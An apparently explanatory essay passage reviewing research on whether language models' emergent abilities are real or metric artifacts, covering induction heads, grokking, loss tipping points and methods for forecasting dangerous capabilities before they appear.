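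On some tasks the loss isn't smooth either. Wei's *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a reply to the critics by the 2022 paper's lead author, plots the loss on a task that involves writing words in phonetic symbols, and the curve has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. On another task, a modified form of arithmetic, the loss curve is only slightly smoother than the score curve.

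Some metrics that award partial credit still have sharp cut-offs, so a jump under one of them doesn't prove that the model's ability jumped. BLEU, a common measure of translation quality, compares runs of one to four words with a reference translation. It multiplies the results together, so a translation with no matching run of four words gets zero. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even a perfect three-word translation scores zero. The kink in Wei's loss curve is a more serious problem for their argument, because loss has no such cut-off.

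### Tokens and steps that depend on each other

Schaeffer and colleagues say openly that tokens are not independent, and treat p^L as an approximation. The error can go in either direction.

Suppose a model answers half of the questions perfectly, and on the other half gets each token right with probability 0.4. Its average accuracy per token is 0.7, so the formula predicts an exact-match score of 2.8%. The real score is about 50%. A model that has learned a method for only some kinds of question will show this pattern, and its exact-match score can be high long before the formula predicts.

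Long tasks can produce the opposite error. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Sinha and colleagues did not find this effect in models that reason at length before answering.

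Under all-or-nothing scoring, a single mistake fails the task, so later mistakes don't change the score. But accuracy also declined when the researchers replaced the earlier turns with fully correct ones. Measuring p on the first few steps and raising it to the power of the total number of steps would therefore overestimate these models' success on the long task.

In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated corporate network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. If the steps came in a fixed order, all were equally hard and one failure ended the attempt, an average of 16 would imply that about a fifth of attempts reached the end, but none did. Some later steps are probably much harder than the rest. If so, an analyst can't tell from a rising average how close a model is to finishing, and would learn more from the success rate at each step, especially the hardest.

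### When only complete success matters

Wei's main reply is that exact match often measures what people want. If you ask a chatbot for 15 + 23, you want 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit doesn't help test whether the model can add, and any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. Berti and colleagues make a similar complaint about edit distance. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

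The objection is stronger for dangerous abilities. Instructions for making a pathogen may produce nothing if they contain one fatal error, and a cyberattack that stops halfway does much less harm. If harm requires every step to succeed, the danger rises as sharply as the exact-match score. Giving the same answers partial credit would smooth the graph without reducing the danger.

The choice of metric can still explain the jump, and partial credit is still worth considering. A forecaster needs a measure that changes early and has a known relation to the outcome that matters, even if it is worthless as a measure of success. Wei agreed that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score that jumps, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any did. In the 2022 work, he and his co-workers could not tell from the improving loss when the scores would rise.

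Another worry is that Schaeffer and colleagues chose their smooth metrics after the fact. They picked tasks on which other people had already found jumps, then picked metrics that removed the jumps. They had a theoretical reason to use edit distance, since the formula implies that it should be roughly linear in the error per token. But with dozens of metrics available, someone looking for either a smooth curve or a jump has a good chance of finding one. A company that tests for a new danger has to choose its metric before it knows the shape of the curve. Quanta Magazine reports a related objection from the computer scientist Tianshi Li, who notes that the 2023 paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will jump, or when.

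Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking*, an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, explains why choosing a metric in advance can be hard. Barak compares a model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost zero to almost certain over a short period. Anyone who measures the height can see the change coming, which so far supports Schaeffer and colleagues.

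But many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a long chain of steps in which one error can ruin the result. Barak argues that we may not know how to break such a task into simpler, predictable parts until we have solved it. Ten-digit arithmetic is already divided into digits, but we might learn which steps of a new kind of cyberattack are hard only from the first model that completes it. On this view, even with a perfect forecast of a model's loss, we may not be able to predict which tasks it will solve beyond those that a model with a tenth of the training computation can solve.

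Wei also responds to the argument that the jump would vanish if researchers tested enough model sizes. He grants that the curve might look smooth up close, but argues that performance would still be flat below some size and rise above it, and that extending the flat part would not predict the rise. The larger test sets in the GPT-3 experiment partly answer this, because they showed that exact match was already rising in the "flat" part, from one tiny success rate to another. A forecaster with enough questions could have seen that rise. Few testers collect that many answers, and for expensive tests they can't.

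### Probability that moves among the wrong answers

A year after the original paper, its three authors and other researchers studied why scores remained so hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of openly available models on twelve well-known multiple-choice tests. At each stage of the calculation that turns a model's raw probabilities into a mark, the researchers measured how closely the score on each question tracked the computing used in training.

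The tester starts with the probability that the model gives to the right option out of everything it could have written. The tester then discards everything except the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. The model gets a mark if the right option has the highest probability. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the original probability tracked the amount of computing closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. After the rescaling, this was true of only about 40%. Marking the answers right or wrong reduced the share further.

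The rescaling does so much damage because it makes the score depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options and splits the rest evenly between the other three. Each of those gets 0.2, and the model earns the mark. If it puts the whole 0.6 on one wrong option, it loses the mark, although its probability for the right answer hasn't changed. A larger model can give the right answer more probability than a smaller one does and still lose the mark, because the probability of a wrong answer has risen by more.

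These movements don't cancel out over a large test, because the mark on each question depends on whether one particular wrong option overtakes the right one, and the average probability of wrong options across the test carries little information about this. To predict the score, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The 2024 study found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tended to rise together, which might help a forecaster. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

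The Brier score, the smooth metric that removed LaMDA's jumps in 2023, also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answer options, and switching to it did not restore the lost predictability. This limits the earlier argument, because a metric can be continuous and show no jump without being much easier to forecast than the metric it replaced.

The high correlations at the first stage support the premise that the probability of the right answer generally improves with scale, but they are weaker evidence that it improves smoothly. The researchers reported the ARC Challenge results mainly as rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the values, so a probability that jumped at one size and barely rose at the others could still have a perfect rank correlation.

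### Forecasting the score that matters

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer and colleagues say that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, but that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), which quotes him as saying of artificial general intelligence, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming."

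The paper establishes the cautious version of the argument, that a jump in an all-or-nothing score is not, by itself, evidence of a sudden change inside a model. It gives testers a practical way to check, by re-marking the answers and enlarging the test. To predict when an ability will appear, someone must also choose the right smooth measure beforehand, forecast its value for a model that doesn't exist yet, and know how that value translates into the score that matters.

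The record of such forecasts is mixed. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published attempts to predict task performance from loss. A linear relation between loss and suitably transformed scores fitted closely in only 39% of cases, and apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. Average performance is easier to predict. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports a usable law for the average error over many tasks, but leaves predictions for individual tasks to later work. An average is less useful to a board, because a threshold usually concerns one dangerous ability.

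Newer methods suggest that part of the problem lies in averaging the loss. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to predict the rest of a model's accuracy curve from the first fifth of its training run. The network received the curve so far and the model's probabilities on 256,000 individual tokens, not just their average. Across 66 tasks, its predictions were off by an average of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves fitted to average loss, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. A version of the network given only past accuracy also beat the S-shaped curves on nine of the ten main benchmarks.

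These are the best signs so far that measurements lost in standard averages can help predict an all-or-nothing score. But the models were small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and most of the scores changed little. On MMLU, always guessing the average accuracy from earlier runs would have been off by only 3.9 points. A method can do well on such curves without having to predict a jump like GPT-3's on addition.

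Two recent reviews take positions between the original ones. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) concludes that well-chosen metrics make task performance less erratic but not regular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says that the metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all of them, because researchers have also found sharp transitions in continuous metrics and in the losses on individual examples.

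## Abrupt changes that remain under smooth metrics

Partial credit can't smooth out a jump in the loss itself, because loss already reflects every small rise in the probability of the right answer. Researchers have found such jumps, mostly by following one model closely through training or by training the same small model many times.

### Induction heads

The best-documented case is a simple trick for continuing repeated text. Suppose a story has mentioned "the Dursleys" and the model now reads "the Durs", where "Durs" and "leys" are, for simplicity, one token each. A model that has the trick will predict "leys", even if the name never came up in training.

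The trick needs two attention heads in different layers of the network. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. As Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) explain in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, the head in the earlier layer adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "leys" now includes the information that it followed "Durs". When "Durs" comes up again, the head in the later layer, called the induction head, uses this information to give most of its weight to "leys". It then raises the probability of "leys" as the next token.

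Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. To measure how much each model benefited from earlier text, they subtracted its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, the difference was under 0.15 until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability late in a passage as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window. The change made a visible bump in the overall loss curve, whereas learning to add numbers would barely affect that curve.

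Two experiments suggest that induction heads caused the improvement. With the standard design, single-layer models cannot form a two-step circuit, and they never improved in this way. When the researchers changed the design so that each head had direct access to the previous token, single-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier. When they removed induction heads from small attention-only models, almost all of the benefit from earlier text disappeared.

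The evidence is weaker for large models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each and could not run the removal experiment at full scale. They concede that something broader may happen in the same window, such as the network first learning to combine its layers, with induction heads as one result. That would change the explanation for the jump, but the jump would still have occurred. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same coincidence in a small model trained on a task that calls for induction. Loss fell suddenly to almost zero as the circuit formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%.

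For a board, a bigger limitation is that the change comes only 1% or 2% of the way through a large model's training. The benefit is also roughly the same size in every model with more than one layer. Anyone who compared only finished models would have seen no jump, because it had already happened in all of them.

The timing of these changes may follow a regular pattern, at least in simple cases. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a simplified model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) and found that the training time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the length of the text. Doubling the length would roughly quadruple that time.

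### Grokking

A network can also learn its training examples perfectly and only much later start to solve new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found this with small tables of arithmetic. One table covered division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. The researchers replaced each number with an arbitrary symbol, trained a network of about 400,000 parameters on half of the table, and tested it on the other half.

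The network was almost perfect on the training half within 1,000 steps. On the unseen half, it improved very little before 100,000 steps and became almost perfect only near 1,000,000. A smooth metric would not have helped, because the loss on the unseen half got worse between about 100 and 100,000 steps. Someone tracking that loss would have concluded that the network was becoming less likely to gain the ability.

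The rise looks steepest on a logarithmic axis, since it may have taken several hundred thousand steps. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a faster case and worked out what the network was doing. They trained a small network on 30% of the 12,769 possible additions modulo 113. It learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means adding two angles, and a full turn takes care of the wrapping. For the sum of a and b, the network's score for each candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

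cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the right answer. For wrong answers the five waves are out of step and largely cancel.

This explanation let the researchers measure the circular method separately from memorised answers. To calculate "restricted loss", they deleted everything except the key frequencies from the network's output and measured how well the circular method did alone. To calculate "excluded loss", they deleted only the key frequencies and measured how well the network did on its training examples.

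| Phase | Passes through the training data | Loss on unseen sums | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Still high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network built the general circular method gradually over about 8,000 passes, during which the loss on unseen sums hardly moved. Training included weight decay, which constantly pushes parameters towards smaller values. The circular method needs smaller parameters than a memorised table, so weight decay favoured it and eventually removed the memorised answers. The sudden improvement came during that removal, when the circular method was already in place.

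Grokking thus gives each side of the dispute some support, because the behaviour changed abruptly even when measured by loss, while the mechanism behind it grew gradually. Windows on Theory describes a similar result for networks that learn parity, which is whether certain bits add up to an odd or even number. Error and loss dropped abruptly, but the weights on the relevant bits had been growing more steadily. In the addition experiment, however, the researchers could define restricted loss only because they had already worked out how the finished network did the addition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this order of work as usual, which limits how well such measures can warn of an ability that no model yet has.

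The main objection is that grokking depends on an unusual training setup. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Power and colleagues found that more training data brought the network's results on the two halves of the table closer together. A large language model processes most of its training text only once, so it has less opportunity to memorise first and generalise later. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, however, more data removed the delay but not the abruptness, and loss on the training and unseen sums fell sharply at the same time.

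### A tipping point in loss

Like the work on induction heads and grokking, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) follows models through training, but it looks for sudden changes in standard test scores. The team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them about every 43 billion tokens, which gives roughly 200 checkpoints in all. They plotted scores on 12 datasets against loss instead of model size, and found that models with the same loss got about the same score, regardless of size.

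On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed. These four were MMLU, a Chinese exam called C-Eval, and a set of school maths problems in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues propose a new definition, in which an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. In symbols, with L for loss and η for the tipping point,

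score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where f rises as loss falls. Because loss falls smoothly with model size when the amount of data is fixed, a tipping point in loss also produces one in size.

To test whether right-or-wrong marking had created the flat stretch, Du and colleagues re-scored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the right option also stayed flat until loss fell to about 2.2. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but they show that it can improve without a model getting better at answering questions. On a test with four options, each right equally often, a model that always answers "A" with complete certainty has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that always gives every option 25% scores 0.75, although neither model uses the question. Only a score below 0.75 shows any ability to tell right answers from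 wrong ones, and models reached such scores only after the tipping point.

This is a serious problem for one part of the metric critique. A smooth metric can improve steadily because it measures something other than the ability in question. Du and colleagues make this point about the BIG-Bench tasks where switching to the Brier score had removed a jump. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues averaged the score over the answer options. If so, only the largest model did better than an uninformed guess.

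The models may have known some of the answers before the tipping point but not yet learned to match them to letters. Zhao and colleagues attribute jumps on MMLU mainly to learning the answer format. But format is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think RACE improved earlier because it is easier. For the maths problems, they report only exact match, so the metric critique may still explain those jumps.

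The change Du and colleagues found is also a bend in the curve rather than a jump. Scores rose gradually past the tipping point, so the first model to cross it would have been only slightly better than chance. A company that tested often enough would have had some time to react. The 2.2 figure doesn't apply to other developers' models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits text into tokens.

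### Identical training, two outcomes

Zhao and colleagues found that small models differing only in random seed fell into two groups, and they tested whether the exact-match metric had created the split. For addition, with 200 networks of each size, they replaced exact match with the loss on the worst token in each answer, a measure with no cut-off, and the two groups remained. One possible objection is that this measure is still harsh, because a single bad digit determines the result.

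Their experiment with MMLU avoids this objection because each answer is a single letter. They took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and retrained it on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They varied the share of MMLU questions and did 80 runs for each mixture. When 5% of the text was MMLU questions, nearly every run scored close to zero. At 10%, some runs stayed close to zero and others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better.

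The loss on the answers also formed separate groups at 10%, and a statistical test rejected a single group (p < 0.001). But the loss on the training text formed one smooth, almost symmetrical hump across the 80 runs, so someone who had only that general measure could not have seen that there were two kinds of model.

The runs near zero in this experiment failed to give a valid letter at all, so they may have differed from the others in format more than in knowledge. Another experiment, on grammar, is less affected by this weakness. The researchers trained small networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct rule of English and a shallow rule based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences for which the two rules give different answers. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, and some scored 0%. Three-layer networks mostly scored around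 70%, with no clear split. However, the ambiguous training examples make such a split more likely, and it is unclear how often ordinary training text does the same.

In the addition experiment, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when the networks reached three layers, although most runs kept failing until the networks were larger. The ability had a real minimum network size, but a developer that trained only one network at each size would probably have overestimated it.

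Suppose that 10%, 40% and 80% of possible training runs would gain a dangerous ability at three successive model sizes. The average across runs rises steadily, but a company with one run at each size would most likely find the ability only in the largest model, with a probability of 43% if the runs are independent. At sizes where some runs gain the ability and others don't, failing to find it in one model is also weak evidence that a second model trained by the same recipe lacks it.

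### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turn the idea that averaging keeps loss regular into a formal model, in which the loss curve is the sum of a huge number of small jumps. They assume that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has each one or lacks it. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful ones first. Finally, they assume that frequency of use follows a power law. The skill in place k on the list helps with a share of tokens equal to

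p(k) = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ

where α is a positive constant and ζ is the number that makes all the shares add up to 1. Let the loss on a token be b if the model lacks the skill it needs and a if the model has it. A model that has learned the first n skills then has an average loss of about

L(n) = a + (b − a)/(αζ) · n^(−α)

This is a power law in the number of skills. If every skill takes the same number of parameters, it is also a power law in model size.

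An example shows how the total loss can fall smoothly even though the model gains each skill abruptly. It uses α = 0.083, which Michaud and colleagues measured on a family of open language models. The other numbers are invented. Each skill needs 1 million parameters. If the model lacks the skill a token depends on, it gives the right token a 5% probability, which is a loss of 3.0. Once it has the skill, the probability rises to 90% and the loss falls to 0.1. Skill number 5,000 is recognising a particular rare type of software flaw, and it matters for about 8 tokens in every million.

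| Parameters | Skills learned | Average loss | Probability of the right token where the flaw matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 1.66 | 5% |
| 2 billion | 2,000 | 1.57 | 5% |
| 4 billion | 4,000 | 1.49 | 5% |
| 8 billion | 8,000 | 1.41 | 90% |
| 16 billion | 16,000 | 1.34 | 90% |

Average loss falls by 0.07 to 0.09 with every doubling. Between 4 and 8 billion parameters, the model goes from almost never recognising the flaw to nearly always recognising it, but this contributes only about 0.00002 to the fall in average loss, which is too little to detect in the total. Partial credit would not help either, because the loss on those tokens stays at 3.0 until the model learns the skill.

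Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to check that real networks can behave this way. It had 500 subtasks, each requiring the network to find three particular bits among 100 and compute whether their sum was odd or even. The frequency of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up much more often than others. As the networks and their training sets grew, total loss fell along a power law, while the networks learned individual subtasks suddenly, roughly from most to least frequent. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers designed the data to satisfy their assumptions.

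The pattern is less clear in real language. In open models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters, Michaud and colleagues found that loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Either most predictions draw on several skills, or models learn much of what they know gradually. The researchers say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete units, and they accept that a smooth process may be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run of each size, so some of the sharp drops could be noise.

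Later work seems to support the idea that loss is a sum over many skills more strongly than the claim that each skill is learned suddenly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) split the loss curve by groups of examples and by directions of change in the parameters. It found breakthroughs that the average had hidden, in natural language as well as in artificial data. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law of skills from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn many skills gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the quantization model usually underestimates how fast loss falls during training.

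### A smooth total and one dangerous skill

The argument for a board holds whichever side of that disagreement is right. If models learn every skill gradually, each over a tenfold range of model sizes, the same calculation still gives a power law with the same exponent, and only the constant in front changes. Since gradual and sudden skills both produce a smooth total, the total isn't evidence of whether a particular dangerous skill will arrive gradually or suddenly. A company has to measure the skill itself to find out.

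Most dangerous tasks need more than one skill. In Michaud and colleagues' model, performance on a task improves gradually if the skills it needs are spread widely along the list of skills, and abruptly if they are close together. A cyberattack may well need common skills, such as reading code, and a few rare ones. An AI system would then be unable to complete the attack until it had learned the rarest skill the attack requires.

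The order of the list also depends on the training data. If a developer adds a large amount of specialist text, the related skills appear more often in the data and move up the list. Under this model, a dangerous skill could appear in a system no larger than the previous one, with hardly any change in its loss on general text.

### From small models to frontier ones

Most of this evidence comes from models far smaller than the ones companies now sell. The grokking networks had well under a million parameters, and the largest model in the work on seeds had 1.5 billion. Du and colleagues used the largest model, with 32 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion training tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training it took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly one and a half times as many as GPT-3.

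These experiments also study only pretraining or small networks trained from scratch on a single task, not the large-scale reinforcement learning that now accounts for much of the difference between models. Abilities could appear more abruptly or more gradually in that stage, and these results give little reason to expect either.

The point about averages carries over best to larger models, because it is arithmetic and holds at any size. It probably gets stronger, since each skill counts for less in the total when a model has more skills. The evidence on induction heads also partly extends to larger models, because the jump appeared at a similar point in training across many sizes. How often jumps occur is much less certain. Du and colleagues warn that larger models will not necessarily have new tipping points.

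The results on seeds are the hardest to extend to larger models. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the 10% MMLU experiment with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, every run scored around chance or better and the split disappeared. Luck may still matter as much in larger models, because the split had appeared on a task the smaller model could only just do, and a frontier model has tasks like that too. Dangerous-capability tests tend to consist of them, because testers choose problems that the current model can't yet reliably solve.

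## Signals that change before the test score does

A company could foresee even a real jump if some measurable quantity, called a precursor, changed first. Researchers studied a fully trained network to find the measure that foreshadowed grokking, but a company needs a precursor for an ability that none of its models has yet. Researchers have looked for such precursors in success rates too low for ordinary tests to detect, in smaller models trained on the task, and in the circuits that form inside a model during training.

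### Measuring a success rate of one in 10,000

Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in every 10,000 attempts. If a tester gives it one attempt at each of 200 such problems, it will score zero 98% of the time. A model that solves them ten times as often will still score zero 82% of the time, so the test will probably show no difference between the two.

*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes PassUntil, a procedure for estimating how often a model answers a question correctly. The model answers the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its choice of words, and a computer marks each answer immediately. This continues until the model has been right r times, where r is 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. The tester gives up after a set number of attempts, usually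 100,000, in case the model can't answer the question at all.

If a model's true success rate on a question is one in 10,000, it needs 20,000 attempts on average to answer correctly twice, and two successes give only a rough estimate of the rate. With 50 equally hard questions, the tester would collect 100 successes in about a million total attempts, and the random error would shrink to about 10% of the rate.

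To turn these measurements into a forecast, Hu and colleagues assume that the loss on each token of the right answer falls as a power law, as in the argument about metrics. The success rate P of a model with N parameters is then

P = e^(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are positive constants. Taking logarithms twice gives

ln(−ln P) = ln c − α·ln N

which is a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The tester fits the line to several small models and extends it. The table shows an invented case in which −ln P halves with every tenfold increase in size.

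| Parameters | Success rate | Expected marks out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.01% | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 1% | 2 |
| 10 billion | 10% | 20 |
| 100 billion | 32% | 63 |

If the line stayed straight, evaluators could calculate the success rates of the two larger models from accurate measurements of the two smaller ones. But an ordinary test would show almost no successes for either of the smaller models.

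Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 0.03 to 2.4 billion parameters and used the smaller models to predict how the largest would score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, they predicted that the largest model in one series would score 5.987%, and it scored 5.990%. This was the most accurate of four predictions. Two others were off by about 2% and 3% of the true score, and the fourth, on a task where the model names films from emoji, was 19% too high.

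These predictions came from fitting a separate line to each question, which matters because success rates rise with model size much faster on some questions than on others. Between the smallest model and the one with 1.5 billion parameters, the success rate on one programming problem rose from 0.4% to 80%. On another, it was zero for the three smallest models and only 0.8% for the model with 1.5 billion parameters.

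The results show that very low success rates can help predict how a slightly larger model will perform. This isn't evidence that the method can predict a jump, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest and scored no more than 6% on any task.

Hu and colleagues tested eight harder tasks in which a model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from examples in the prompt. On five of them, progress sped up as models grew rather than following a straight line, an effect they call accelerated emergence. On the other three, one or both of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. The researchers could fit curves to the results afterwards, but they acknowledge that they cannot yet predict performance on such tasks.

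Mathematically, a chain of reasoning steps would make progress slow down rather than speed up, as the hardest step becomes the limit. A tentative explanation for the speed-up is that a model can contain several methods for the same task, and a better method overtakes the one responsible for the early successes. A forecast based on those early successes would then be too low, which is more dangerous for a company than a forecast that is too high.

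Rare successes can also be flukes. Some of the films had common words such as "it" as titles, and small models produced these about as often as large ones did, so Hu and colleagues removed those questions. They also couldn't use multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses among four options is right 25% of the time, which would hide a success rate of one in 10,000.

A related method forecasts what an existing model will do when far more people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each of a set of prompts was to produce harmful output, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They used the ten most effective prompts to fit a line for how the highest probability grew with the number of prompts, then extended it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast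 was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that later users write the same kinds of prompts as the testers, and it can't show what a larger model will be able to do.

Repeated sampling is impractical for long tasks such as simulated cyberattacks, but splitting the task into milestones means fewer attempts are needed. Phuong and co-workers tested two Gemini 1.0 models on four milestones, and each model failed ten times at each one, producing the record that Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues analysed. From each model's 40 failures, Phuong and co-workers calculated that a complete attempt had less than a 1 in 2,700 chance of succeeding. To get a similar bound from complete attempts alone, they would have needed almost 10,000 failures in a row. But the calculation treats the milestones as independent, and later research found that such estimates can be too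 low. With no successes on record, a forecaster also has no success rate to extrapolate.

### Fine-tuning smaller models on the task

A model that fails a task when prompted may succeed after fine-tuning (extra training on examples of that task). In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning made an ability appear in weaker models, and the more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They used this pattern to predict how capable a model would have to be to show the ability without fine-tuning.

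They start with several checkpoints from the training run of a small model, all of which score around chance. They fine-tune copies of each checkpoint on different amounts of data, often down to a few hundred examples. For each amount, they look for the pretraining loss at which accuracy starts to climb, using the formula

accuracy = A·max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the climb begins, B is the score before the climb and A is its slope. With less fine-tuning data, the climb begins at a lower loss, so only a better model can benefit. They describe this shift as

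E(D) = k·(ln D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants fitted to the results. Finally, they set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. The resulting E is the loss at which they expect a model to start succeeding without fine-tuning.

Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion. The forecasts were within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests they tried. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the method would still have worked. It could forecast results at up to 4.3 times the training computation of the remaining checkpoints on MMLU, 3.9 times on a set of school maths problems, 2.3 times on a grammar test and 1.9 times on a test of common-sense questions.

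A margin of 0.1 is less strict than it sounds. In a separate forecast for difficult programming problems, Snell and colleagues predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed at a loss about 0.15 below that of the largest one. They estimated that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion parameters, up from 70 billion. At that rate, an error of 0.1 could mean roughly a threefold error in model size. Nobody can check the forecast, because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model that large.

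When the method failed, its errors were often large. Without the last three checkpoints, the MMLU forecast missed by 0.66, and without the last four it missed by 2.3. Allowing for the method's own estimate of its uncertainty would not have helped in the first case, where even the low end of the 90% range for the error was 0.50. On the common-sense questions, one random selection of fine-tuning examples gave an error of 0.035 and another gave 1.56, and a forecaster who had drawn only one selection could not have known whether its error was small or large.

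A forecast that extends to four times the current computation is useful if a company increases computation gradually. In the 2022 examples of emergence on MMLU, however, the first successful model used 14 to 66 times as much computation as the next smaller one in its family, so a forecast from the smaller model would not have extended far enough.

For a dangerous ability, the company would also need examples of the dangerous task and would have to train models to do it. Snell and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may work less well on agents' tasks, which combine many skills. They also don't know whether fine-tuning makes a change inside the model happen earlier or only reveals an ability the model already has. Either way, if outsiders can fine-tune the model, the company should treat a success after fine-tuning as a present danger as well as a forecast.

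### A circuit that forms first

Induction heads, the circuits that let a model continue repeated text, offer the best conditions for an internal precursor because researchers know how they work. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, could predict when they would form before training even began. The number of training tokens needed is roughly

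e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38

where B is the number of passages the model processes in each training step and C is the length of each passage in tokens. Doubling B, for example, raises the number of tokens by about 55%. Predictions and results had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives the same answer for every run with the same settings, so it can't explain why some runs take longer than others.

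Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to predict when the ability would appear in individual training runs. Howe trained 30 two-layer networks on a highly repetitive artificial language, changing only the random seed. The ability needs two attention heads, and the precursor was the earlier one. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer gave at least 10% of its attention to the previous token. The ability counted as present when repetition lowered the network's loss by at least 2 in two consecutive evaluations. A drop of 2 makes the right token about seven times as probable.

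The ability appeared 5,650 to 7,400 steps into training, and it tended to appear earlier in runs with earlier alarms. The rank correlation was 0.977, where 1 would mean the two orders matched exactly. The median warning time was 975 steps, or about 15% of the training completed when the ability appeared.

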